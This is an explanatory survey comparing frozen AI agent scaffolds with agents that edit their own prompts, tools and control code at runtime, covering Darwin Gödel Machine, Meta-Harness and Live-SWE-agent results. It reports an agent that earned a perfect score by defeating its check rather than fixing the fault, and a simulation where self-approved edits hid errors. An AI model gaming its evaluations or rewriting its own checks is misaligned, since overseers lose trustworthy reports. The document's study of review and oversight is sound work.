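# Fixing an AI agent's scaffold before deployment versus letting the agent edit it while it runs

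## What a scaffold is and when it can change

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. On its own, the model takes in text and returns text. To fix a bug, it also needs instructions, a way to open files and run commands, a place to store earlier findings, and code that decides when to call the model again and when to stop. Researchers call this software the scaffold, and many now call it the harness. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) represent an agent as a pair (θ, Σ). Here θ stands for the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and Σ stands for a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

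Changing Σ is usually faster and easier to undo than changing θ. A developer can do it by hand or run a developer-time search, an automated loop that proposes scaffolds, scores them on tasks and keeps the better ones. The disagreement is over whether the developer should then freeze the scaffold, deploying one version that the agent cannot change, or let the deployed agent keep rewriting it while working, which is called runtime self-editing here. Freezing may lose very little if the search tasks resemble the real ones, but it may lose a good deal if the useful changes depend on things nobody knew before deployment. A middle option is the reviewed release, a new version built from deployment experience that takes effect only after tests or human approval outside the agent's control.

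### A small coding agent

A coding agent might have a fixed model, whose weights stay the same, and a scaffold that can change. The prompt includes an instruction to reproduce a bug before trying to fix it. A search tool takes a word and returns every line of the repository that contains it. A memory rule saves one note after each finished task and loads the latest twenty notes at the start of the next. A retry loop runs the tests after each attempt and, if they fail, calls the model again with the error message, up to three times. If the retry limit is raised to six, or the search tool returns whole functions instead of single lines, the same weights may solve a different set of bugs.

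Real scaffolds do more than this. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven jobs: running the main loop, offering tools and skills, building each model input, keeping memory, shortening histories that grow too long, dividing work among several loops, and maintaining the sandboxes, permissions and logs. The paper keeps the final assessment, which scores a run, outside the scaffold. An agent may revise its own provisional checks but never the final assessment, because changing that assessment could raise its score without improving its work.

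Changing the scaffold can greatly affect an agent's performance even when the model stays the same. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) analysed the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and found large gaps between scaffolds running the same model, well beyond the standard errors of most entries. It also found that a good scaffold cannot make up for a model that plans and debugs badly. Wei and colleagues report a starker case on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet work. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, went from 29.9% to 77.6% after an automated search revised its written instructions and runtime code. The stronger GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% with the initial instructions and code. The comparison does not control for cost, so it provides little evidence about which approach would be the cheaper way to reach 77%.

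Until recently, developers did nearly all of this work by hand, reading the records of failed runs, guessing at a cause and rewriting a prompt or a tool. Automated search then took over part of the work. ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) had a model write whole agent programs, and Meta-Harness later searched over scaffold code using earlier code, scores and run records. Agents that edit themselves soon followed, including Live-SWE-agent, which builds its own tools while it works on a software issue. The idea of self-modification is much older than language models. Ren and colleagues trace it to EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that modified its own rules of thumb while a person pruned the bad ones, and to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial.

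### Four times at which a scaffold can change

| When | In the coding agent | Who proposes | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A search tries many retry loops and the best one ships | Developers, or an automated search | Developers, after tests |
| In a new release | A month of logs leads to a better search tool for every user | Developers, or an agent that reads the logs | Tests or people outside the agent's control |
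| Between tasks | After one bug, the agent rewrites its prompt for the next | The deployed agent, or a second agent that watches it | Often the agent itself or an automatic check, sometimes the user |
| Within a task | Halfway through a bug, the agent adds a tool and uses it at once | The deployed agent | Often nobody, sometimes a permission check |

A release and an edit between tasks can both put a new scaffold in place after one job and before the next. The difference is approval. Wei and colleagues' definition of a self-evolving scaffold allows for human approval, and an overnight self-edit that requires it is effectively a reviewed release on a very short cycle. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar, called an "Evolution Agent". It reads the records of past runs, traces failures to a part of the scaffold, proposes a revision, and tests it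 on held-out tasks or replayed runs. The revision goes live only if it helps without breaking cases the agent had already solved. Changes to permissions, network access, credentials, deployment or human review go to a person first.

The agent that does the work need not be the one that proposes edits. In *EvoTest* (2025), a separate evolver agent reads the transcript after each attempt at a task and rewrites the prompt, memory, settings and tool routines before the next attempt at the same task. This arrangement falls somewhere between the last two rows of the table. Edits also differ in how much they affect: one made for a single bug is worth making only if it helps enough with that bug, while one carried forward can help or harm all later work.

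The published names for these times use the phrase "test time", which does not mean deployment here. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls change within a task "intra-test-time" and change between tasks "inter-test-time", and *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same pair. The 2025 survey classes some methods that learn before deployment as inter-test-time. It also labels the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, "test-time", although its loop runs on benchmark tasks. That loop is developer-time search, because a developer could freeze the winning agent before any user touched it.

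### What counts as editing

A coding agent might write a ten-line script to count failing tests, run it and delete it. Few people would call this a change to the scaffold. The script runs through the shell like any other command and is part of what Ren and colleagues call execution state, which lasts only until the task ends.

The agent might also save a note to memory, such as a reminder that the tests need a local database running. This changes the stored text but not the memory rule that decides when to save and what to load. Wei and colleagues make roughly the same distinction. They hold that appending logs or shortening a history under fixed rules leaves the scaffold unchanged, while changing the memory policy or learning a reusable procedure can revise it.

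By contrast, some changes outlast the task and alter how the agent goes about the next one. Examples are adding a permanent search tool that understands the company's file names, rewriting the system prompt to drop the instruction about reproducing bugs, and rewriting the control loop so that the agent tries ten times. Ren, Wei, Gao and their colleagues would all count these as changes to the agent.

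A frozen scaffold, in which the prompt, tools, memory rule and loop never change, may still let the agent write code and accumulate notes for months. Critics of freezing who say the agent "cannot learn" and defenders who say it "still has memory" may therefore be describing the same system.

The line is also less sharp than these examples suggest. If the agent keeps the script and saves a note of where it is and when to run it, every later task has a new tool, even though the tool list hasn't changed. Notes can also serve as instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has instruction files that users write, named CLAUDE.md, and an "auto memory" of notes that the model writes for itself. According to Anthropic, both load at the start of every conversation (for the memory, only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index), and the model treats both as context rather than enforced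 configuration. Under Anthropic's *permission modes*, which set what the agent may do without asking, the .claude folder is a protected location because it holds the agent's own configuration, sometimes including a CLAUDE.md file. Memory notes are exempt in ordinary sessions. Adding "skip the slow tests" to .claude/CLAUDE.md therefore triggers a special check that adding it to the memory index does not, though the model will read it at the start of the next conversation either way.

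Letta, a company with a coding agent, lets its agents change their own scaffold. They can write "mods", which run as fully trusted code inside the agent's process and can add tools, event hooks and even permission policies as soon as the program reloads. Letta distinguishes mods, which change the limits within which the agent works, from skills, which teach it how to do a task. Claude Code can also write mods, but it saves them in a protected folder.

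Researchers do not agree on one test for whether an agent has changed its scaffold. Fu and colleagues separate the infrastructure that the system provides from the code that an agent makes for itself, which puts temporary tools and reusable skills in the same class. Gao and colleagues require a persistent effect on behaviour. By their rule, an agent that builds a tool mid-task, calls it twenty times and throws it away has not evolved, even though it changed its own tool set while running. For the dispute over freezing scaffolds, the more useful test is whether the agent can alter the prompt, tools, memory rules or control code used in its later model calls, in this task or any other. This test excludes one-off scripts and stored facts. A note that works as a standing instruction is a borderline case, and whoever freezes a scaffold has to decide whether to allow it.

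### Measuring a scaffold

Comparing these options requires some measure of how good a scaffold is. Let V(h, x) be the expected success of scaffold h on task x with the model held fixed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, supply the pieces. The agent runs on x under h and leaves a trajectory, the full record of its actions and what came back. A test then returns R = 1 if the trajectory solves the task and R = 0 if it does not. Averaged over many runs, that gives

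V(h, x) = E[R | h, x],

which is simply the chance of success. If the coding agent fixes a certain bug in three runs out of five, the estimate of V is 0.6.

A search looks for the h with the highest average V over its tasks, but it relies on estimates, so researchers want held-out tasks that are used only to measure the result. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) used no held-out tasks in its Terminal-Bench 2.1 experiments. It generated ten candidate scaffolds, with one attempt per task in each round, and used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score, on the grounds that the benchmark is small and expensive and a split would weaken the search. Wang and colleagues object that this practice breaks the usual separation of training and test data.

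Suppose 22 of the 89 tasks are coin flips for every candidate scaffold and the other 67 always come out the same way. One pass over the tasks then has a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, and the best of ten equally good scaffolds will score, on average, about 4 points above its true level. Running the winner again would remove that luck from its score. But if its prompt contains a hint that happens to suit only these 89 tasks, the new score will still be inflated, and held-out tasks are needed to measure how well the scaffold works on other tasks.

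An average can also rise while some tasks get worse. A change from h to h′ causes a regression if the agent could do x before the change and V(h′, x) is now clearly lower than V(h, x). *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured regressions in scaffolds that are extended from outside, as when a vendor ships new features. The researchers started a fresh agent at each stage and added tools, skills or specialist agents to which a lead agent could delegate. They left the old tasks unchanged and kept everything those tasks needed available. Performance still fell by 12.1% with more tools, 13.8% with more skills and 46.4% with more specialist agents. Regressions are therefore a risk when a vendor updates a scaffold as well as when an agent edits its own.

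Held-out tasks from the same benchmark cannot reveal distribution shift, a difference between the tasks or environment of development and those of deployment, because they come from the same source as the search tasks. If the search ran on small repositories, the coding agent may be deployed at a company whose full test suite takes forty minutes. A retry loop that runs every test after every attempt works badly there, however well it scored before release. An agent with a frozen scaffold can still write a script that runs only the relevant tests and leave itself a note about it, but it cannot stop its own retry loop from calling the full suite. The claim in *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) that a static policy "cannot accommodate distribution shifts encountered at test time" is therefore too strong if "static" means a frozen scaffold.

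With this notation the opening question becomes a sum. Let h₀ be the frozen scaffold, let x₁ to xₙ be the tasks that deployment brings, and let hₜ be the scaffold the agent would have had by task t if it had been free to edit. Freezing then costs

Σₜ [V(hₜ, xₜ) − V(h₀, xₜ)]

in expected successes. (For edits made within a task, hₜ has to include the power to edit.) Gao and colleagues set self-evolving agents a goal of the same shape, the total utility over a sequence of tasks. The sum can be negative, since an agent's edits can cause regressions like anyone else's, and a positive sum still has to cover the computing and checking that the edits require.

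## The case for searching, reviewing and freezing

When a developer improves a scaffold before freezing it, the agent has less to gain from editing it, starting with the first user's first task. People who favour freezing want developers to make as much of this improvement as possible before deployment. They regard it as development work that should be done in a sandbox, with plenty of time and computing power, and result in a product that somebody can inspect before anyone relies on it.

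The idea is older than today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued for picturing advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, rather than as one agent that keeps rewriting itself. Developing new services would be a separate service. The argument depends on a distinction between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent because the child learns fast, and an expert intelligent because of what the expert can already do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, the expert would still have that competence. Learning and competence are hard to separate in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them. A training algorithm produces a system that does not contain the algorithm, and each release can be "a fixed, stable software object".

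Several advantages follow, according to Drexler. A translation service does not have to include the systems used to develop AI. The developer can use far more data and computing on an improvement than any single job would justify, and can pool the experience of many deployed copies, as a maker of self-driving cars learns from its whole fleet. A stable product can also be tested at length before release. Of these advantages, testing most directly favours a frozen version. Pooled experience favours a central developer, but that developer might still release upgrades often, and Drexler expected upgrades.

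Drexler was writing before language-model agents, which blur the distinction a little. An agent that reads an unfamiliar repository and changes its plan halfway is learning something during the task. But it can do that with a frozen scaffold, so the case for keeping scaffold development separate still holds.

Some current systems follow the same principle. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a version-controlled library of skills, which are written procedures for an agent. The build process copies these skills into each deployed agent by default, though a configuration file can name some to fetch live. *A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows* (2026) goes further by removing the model from the final pipeline. An externally hosted model works out an analysis against an empty database, and the system keeps the operations that the chosen outputs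 depend on. The resulting pipeline then runs on the private data, and people can inspect it, replay it or make small revisions.

### The search loop

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example of developer-time search. The search started with a deliberately bare coding agent that had a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and two tools: a command shell and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python repositories. Each round went as follows.

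1. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of one of the parent's failures and writes up one general improvement in the form of a GitHub issue.
3. The parent implements that issue in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, to show that it can still edit code, and then 50 more. If it solves over 40% and ranks among the top two so far, it attempts another 140.
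5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores worse than its parent.

The choice of parent balances quality against neglect. If αᵢ is the share of tasks that agent i solves and nᵢ is the number of working children it already has, its weight is

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ),

and its chance of selection is wᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, which drops to 0.1 once it has four. A childless agent that solves only 20% gets about 0.05. The search therefore still tries the weak agent about half as often as the much better one that has had several turns.

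After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each edit built on the latest working version, the search reached only 23.0%. Always choosing the best agent as the parent gave 39.7%, and having the original agent make all the edits gave 39.0%. Three repeat runs of the full method on Polyglot, a cheaper benchmark in several programming languages, had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests these gaps are not just due to chance.

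The archive matters because good designs sometimes descend from bad ones. The winner's line of descent includes two versions that scored worse than their parents. A deployed agent could keep its own archive, but someone would have to use the bad versions while it explored. Many of them would be broken, since only 51.3% of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run could still do basic code editing. In a sandbox, a broken agent wastes some computing and is discarded. Newer models probably break themselves less often, but keeping the broken versions away from users is still an advantage.

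Zhang and colleagues ran the loop without a human approval step and did not deploy the agents it found. The case for freezing adds two steps at the end: a person examines the winning agent, and the developer then freezes it.

### What the search found and where it worked

Any programmer would recognise most of the useful edits. After them, the editor could show a range of lines and replace one string instead of overwriting the file. The control code was changed to try again when a patch was empty or changed only test files, and later to generate several solutions and have a model choose among them. None of these changes is specific to one user or one repository, so a single scaffold could plausibly serve everyone.

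The result was about as good as careful human work. OpenHands, the best open-source agent checked by the SWE-bench team at the time, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. One run of the search took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Much of that money went on evaluation, since running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, compared with $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks with a cheaper model. A vendor pays for the search once and can spread the cost over every later task.

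Zhang and colleagues then moved the finished agents to models and benchmarks that the search had not used.

| Search ran on | Agent then ran on | Starting agent | Finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
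| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues take all of this as evidence that the improvements are general. The agent from the SWE-bench search supports that reading well, since it gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, nearly as much as the 16.5 from a search on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent gives it little support. It gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, where a direct search gained 30, and with other models on Polyglot it solved only about three more tasks out of 225. One possible reason is that SWE-bench tasks often need changes across several files, while Polyglot tasks mostly need one new file, so improving the tools for finding and editing code helps less on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues also expect different kinds of task to need somewhat different scaffolds. "One scaffold for every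 user" is then better read as one scaffold for each broad kind of work, a claim that stricter held-out tests have since examined.

Later searches make more use of the archive. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added two ways of proposing an edit. One compares an agent's records on two tasks to separate a recurring flaw from an accident. The other compares two agents from different branches on the same task and asks the unsuccessful agent to adopt what worked for the other. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, the search raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though some of that score is due to the stronger model. The second kind of comparison needs different agents that have tried the same tasks. A developer's search routinely produces them, but an agent working alone for one user usually has no others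 to compare itself with.

### Giving the proposer the whole record

A search can only test the edits that its proposer thinks of. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Meta-Harness* that earlier methods gave the proposer too little information. Many gave it a score or a short summary, and the feedback for one step ranged from 100 to 30,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. In Meta-Harness the proposer is a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6. It uses ordinary commands to search a folder that holds the source code, scores and full run records of every earlier candidate. In the most demanding experiment it opened a median of 82 files per round, about two fifths of them code and another two fifths run records. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and finishes in a few hours.

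The run records mattered most. They often show where a candidate failed, whereas scores show only that it did. In a comparison on text classification, a proposer that saw only code and scores produced scaffolds with a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding model-written summaries of the runs raised the median only to 34.9%. With the raw records, the median was 50.0%, higher than the accuracy of the best scaffold produced without them.

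Lee and colleagues tested the results in three areas. The text-classification search used three datasets, in which GPT-OSS-120B had to predict criminal charges, diseases or chemical ingredients after seeing labelled examples. The chosen scaffold averaged 48.6% on test items, against 40.9% for ACE, the strongest hand-designed competitor, and used less than a quarter as much added text. On nine datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1% to ACE's 70.2%. It came first or tied for first on six, but lost to ACE by seven points on FiNER, a set of financial documents. The lead shrank from 7.7 points to 2.9, either because the scaffold was partly fitted to the original datasets or because the new ones left less room to improve.

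In mathematics, the search looked for a better way to retrieve solved problems as examples, using 250 olympiad problems and one model, GPT-OSS-20B. Lee and colleagues then ran the winning scaffold on 200 new problems with that model and four others. All five scored higher than they did without retrieval, by 4.7 points on average. This is a fair test of whether the scaffold works on new problems and, for four of the models, on models not used in the search. The average gain over plain keyword retrieval was only 1.3 points, so keyword retrieval alone would have given most of the benefit.

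The third area was Terminal-Bench 2, where Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks. The resulting scaffold reached 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built scaffold it extended. This is weak evidence about new tasks, but the winning edit is easy to understand. It adds about 80 lines of code that list the installed languages, package managers, files and available memory before the first model call, which saves the agent a few turns of exploration. Such an edit ought to help in many unfamiliar environments, because it inspects whichever environment the agent is running in.

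### Freezing a way of learning

The best text-classification scaffold stores labelled examples in a growing memory as they arrive one at a time. For each new item, it builds a prompt that lists every valid label, shows the most relevant stored example of each, and sets similar examples with different labels side by side. A variant that is cheaper to run asks the model for a draft answer, retrieves five examples that support the draft and five that count against it, and asks the model to keep or revise the draft.

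The agent learns a great deal during this process, even though nobody changes the code. The same model averages 27.4% on the three search datasets with no examples, and 48.6% with the full memory and the searched rule for using it. The search scored each candidate by how well the model did after seeing the examples, so it was in effect a search for a good way to learn.

A developer can try out many learning rules in advance and freeze the one that works best, which is the strongest answer to the complaint that a frozen agent cannot improve on the job. However, the memory in these experiments starts empty for each dataset and receives correct labels, which many deployments never provide. A fixed rule also restricts the agent to the form of learning that the search found. With this rule, the agent can store another example of a rare disease, but it cannot decide that it needs a medical database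 and build a tool to consult one.

### What a reviewer can examine

A supervisor who oversees a bank's credit models expects any change to have a cause, a test result, an approver and a way to undo it. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, argues that scaffold edits fit this practice because an edit is a difference between two versions of a text. A person can read it, connect it to a test and undo it by restoring the old version. A change to a model's weights does not break down into named parts in the same way. Akhtyamov distinguishes auditable changes from reproducible behaviour. People can use a log to prove exactly which scaffold was running, but the agent may still behave differently if the provider changes the underlying model.

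The records used to test an edit deserve as much attention as the edit itself. Akhtyamov simulated a queue of customer-screening alerts, with a simple rule in place of the agent and random edits in place of a language model's proposals. After a change in the regulations, the old rule flagged too many customers. One version of the system accepted an edit only if it passed a test on past cases, relabelled to match the new regulations. It accepted 144 of 7,449 candidates, and none of them raised the error rate on past cases outside the test. Another version accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent work. It accepted 309 harmful edits, and in 49 of 90 runs the system ended up missing more than a tenth of the cases it should have flagged. Analysts had checked every flagged case but only one in twenty of the cleared ones, so an edit that simply flagged fewer people appeared to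 reduce errors.

This simulation shows why an agent's view of its own recent errors is a poor basis for approving its edits, though it cannot show how often a real agent would go wrong. Akhtyamov uses it to defend changes made after deployment, provided they pass an outside test, so it supports review more than freezing.

Having a version to return to is useful even when everyone acts in good faith. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes work on TaoLive's digital avatar agent, in which AI sorts the failures and proposes edits, while a developer confirms the plan, runs the evaluation and decides what to promote. The first round raised accuracy from 82.40 to 92.13 but left effectiveness, the other main measure, at 84.16. A developer who looked only at accuracy might have stopped there. The second round brought both measures above 92.5. The third and fourth added rules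 for rare cases and made one or both measures worse, so the team went back to the second version.

A more serious problem is that an agent can score well by cheating. In a side experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one agent earned a perfect score by defeating the check instead of fixing the fault, so a reviewer has to read the winning change as well as its test results. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) makes the milder point that selection by score alone can favour brittle or expensive agents. In the main Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the model that diagnosed failures could see the benchmark's private tests, so hard-coded answers were a real possibility. Zhang and colleagues read logs and edits by hand and found none. Lee and colleagues did the same for Terminal-Bench 2 and also ran an automatic search for text from specific tasks.

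### Long, numerous and hard to read

This approach depends on people understanding what a search produces, and they may not be able to. The scaffolds from Meta-Harness are between 100 and 1,000 lines long, and its mathematics search alone produced 109 candidates. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make a system's internal logic too complex for people to understand or oversee.

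The number of candidates is the easier problem, since nobody needs to read the rejected ones. A reviewer can follow the separate edits that produced the winner, often with their own tests. The length of the code is also manageable, because a programmer who knows the system can review a thousand lines in a day. Lee and colleagues point out that overfitting in code tends to be visible, as a chain of special cases or a table of memorised answers.

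Tangled code is a better objection, but developers can address it before the search begins. *HELIX* (2026) divides a scaffold into eight declared parts, including the prompt, the tools, the main loop, the rule for accepting an answer and the permissions policy, and makes each change traceable to its source. A reviewer can then quickly check that an edit described as improving a search tool hasn't changed the permissions. Developers can also make simplicity part of the score. Meta-Harness already lets a search trade accuracy against the amount of text it feeds the model, and code length could be treated the same way.

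Reviewers will still miss some problems when they read a scaffold. Early in the Terminal-Bench 2 search, the proposer combined some bug fixes with a prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself. Most reviewers would have approved that prompt. The score fell from 64.4% to 58.9%, and a second candidate with the same prompt scored 57.8%. After reading the run records, the proposer concluded that the agent was deleting things it still needed, and without the new prompt the score recovered to 63.3%. The problem showed up only in test runs, and a developer can justify many of those for a scaffold that will go to every user. If a thousand users each have an agent that rewrites its own scaffold, there may soon be a thousand scaffolds to read and test, and they will keep changing while the reviewers work.

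## The case for editing while the agent works

A developer can only prepare a scaffold for situations that somebody thought to test. People who want deployed agents to edit their own scaffolds argue that this leaves out too many situations, and that a search before release is often too expensive or has nothing suitable to run on. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument in detail and presents a system whose agent can rewrite most of its own scaffold mid-task.

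### What a search before release can lack

Many teams have no test tasks that resemble their real work. Krentsel and colleagues cite interviews with teams that run agents in production, and 75% of those teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark set. To build one, a team has to collect typical tasks, decide what counts as a good outcome and reproduce the agent's environment. If the agent repairs a company's network, the team might need a copy of the network that breaks in realistic ways.

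The lack of tests is a problem for self-editing too. Without tests, an agent can still notice that a command failed or that a tool returned pages of useless output, and it can fix those problems with some confidence. It has much less evidence about whether an edit changes how often its finished work is correct. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that agents that modify their own code need a trusted test signal, and deployment does not automatically provide one.

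Repeated trials of long tasks take a lot of agent time, and some agent runs already last days or weeks. A typical Meta-Harness search tries about 60 scaffolds. If each trial took a week, trying each scaffold once on one task would take 60 weeks of agent time. Running the trials in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total agent time. A search also tends to use results from finished runs, whereas an agent at work may notice on the first morning that its procedure is wasteful. A developer could search on shorter tasks instead, but this would help only if the result carried over to long ones.

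Environments also change. When a company replaces a service or its users start asking for different things, a search that still runs on last year's tasks may improve a score that no longer matters. This is a good argument against freezing a scaffold for years, but a weaker one against refreshing the tasks and shipping a new version every month, unless the environment changes faster than that.

Finally, some evidence turns up only during the work. Suppose an agent that is diagnosing a fault realises that most of the diagnostic output it receives is irrelevant. With a frozen scaffold, it can ignore the output or leave itself a note, but the code that builds each model input will keep including it. The coding agent whose retry loop runs a forty-minute test suite has the same problem. Krentsel and colleagues think the agent is well placed to make the repair itself, because its scaffold is code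 stored in files and it already has tools for reading, changing and testing code. This argument would apply even if the developer had excellent tests and plenty of money.

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) worry that a search before deployment builds its improvements into one fixed agent, which may suit only the benchmark and model used in the search. They also object to the cost, citing the $22,000 Darwin Gödel Machine run. They propose an agent that makes its tools after it has seen the bug.

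### Writing tools for one bug

Live-SWE-agent is a small modification of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent of about 100 lines whose only tool is a bash shell.

1. The agent receives a repository and a description of the issue to fix.
2. Its opening prompt says that it can write its own tools in Python and that they need not be general. The prompt also tells it to make at least a simple tool for editing files.
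3. At each step the agent issues one command, which may do ordinary work, create a script or run a script that it made earlier.
4. The control code returns the output along with a message that asks the agent to reflect on its steps so far and decide whether a new tool would help with this issue.
5. The loop continues until the agent submits a fix or reaches a limit of 250 steps or $3. The tools are then thrown away.

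One of the issues came from Open Library, a codebase for cataloguing books. Some of its test cases were binary records in MARC, a format libraries use for catalogue entries, and neither a person nor a model can read these files directly. The agent wrote a script that opened a record with the project's own code and printed the title and languages. It could then see what the test cases contained and check its fix against them.

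Xia and colleagues argue against making such tools in advance because an agent has to start on a problem before it knows what it needs. For example, it wasn't obvious from the issue that a MARC reader would help. They add that an agent often revises a tool after trying it, and that a scaffold with every conceivable tool could overwhelm or mislead the model. Ke and colleagues found that extra tools lowered performance by 12.1%, which gives some support to that last point.

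Many of the tools were much less specialised. When Xia and colleagues grouped the scripts by similarity, they found clear clusters for editing, viewing and searching files. One search script skipped irrelevant folders, showed the lines around each match and stopped after 20 results. A developer could easily have supplied that script before release. The argument for waiting until the agent is running applies to tools like the MARC reader, or to a script the agent wrote to trace definitions and references in Go code. The Go script helped the agent solve an issue that the best earlier agent had failed to solve.

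### How much the tools helped

Xia and colleagues ran Live-SWE-agent once on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and compared its scores with already published results for mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 to $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 to $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 to $0.68 |
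| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 to $0.48 |

All four models improved, by between 3.2 and 4.8 points. That is a consistent gain for very little money.

To find out where the gain came from, Xia and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 50 of the problems with parts of the method removed. Plain mini-SWE-agent solved 62%. Adding the prompt that permits tools raised this to 64%, and adding the reflection message as well raised it to 76%. The reflection message therefore seems to matter more than permission to write tools, although it raised the average number of tools only from 2.92 to 3.28. It may have led to better tools, or it may have helped by making the model stop and think after every step. No run used the reflection message without the tools, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

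The size of the 14-point gain is also not very reliable. It amounts to seven of the 50 problems, and the same change gained only 4.8 points on the full benchmark of 500. GPT-5-mini lost 2 points on the 50 problems but gained 3.2 on the full benchmark.

On the 50-problem set, GPT-5-Nano, the weakest model, fell from 44% to 14%, a drop too large to dismiss as noise. Xia and colleagues read its run records and found that it did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. They conclude that stronger models benefit more from writing tools. The 50-problem results fit that pattern, but on the full benchmark Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest scores, gained no more than GPT-5-mini. A safer reading is that a model has to be good enough to write useful tools, but the gain doesn't clearly grow beyond that point.

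These results date from November 2025. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on the benchmark and two other models had passed 96%, according to Vals AI's leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). All three used mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench describes as a simple loop with no special scaffold structure. Better models raised the plain agent's best score by about 23 points in under a year, several times what tool-writing had added. Tool-writing may still help on harder work, but this benchmark can measure almost no further improvement now that the plain agent solves 97% of it. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a later agent that also revises its software during a continuing task, but it includes no controlled comparison with Live-SWE-agent.

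### The comparison with searched agents

Xia and colleagues also compared Live-SWE-agent with three agents produced by search before deployment, using a subset of 60 SWE-bench Verified problems. Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0%, compared with 50.0% for the Self-Improving Coding Agent, 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parent agents by how well their descendants do. The last two searches each used more than 500 hours of computing, while Live-SWE-agent needed no search. This result appears to strongly favor editing at runtime.

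All four agents used GPT-5-mini to attempt the problems, so the model does not explain the gap. (The searches used the larger GPT-5 to write their edits.) However, Xia and colleagues again reused published figures for the other agents, and the search that produced the 50.0% kept breaking down partway through.

A bigger problem is that the agents had different starting points. The three searches began with an agent that solved 40% of the 60 problems. Live-SWE-agent began with mini-SWE-agent, which solves 59.8% of the full benchmark with the same model. Xia and colleagues give no score for plain mini-SWE-agent on the 60 problems, but if it scored about the same there, it would have beaten all three searched agents without writing any tools. The comparison may mostly show that mini-SWE-agent was a good scaffold.

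The full benchmark allows a closer comparison. A longer Huxley-Gödel Machine search, starting from a better agent, found one that solved 61.4% of all 500 problems with GPT-5-mini, 1.6 points below Live-SWE-agent and 1.6 above plain mini-SWE-agent. Even this comparison slightly favors the searched agent, because the search used the same 500 problems.

Search has also improved since then. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a score of 78.3% on the 60 problems. That result used a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it does not show that search beats tool-writing. The earlier comparison did not show the reverse either.

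### Was Live-SWE-agent's scaffold frozen?

Defenders of freezing can fairly count Live-SWE-agent as an example of a frozen scaffold, because its control loop, opening prompt, reflection message and one built-in tool never change. Xia and colleagues write that the mechanism "leaves the underlying scaffold unchanged". A developer could review and freeze these few parts before shipping them, and every customer's agent would still write a MARC reader when it needed one.

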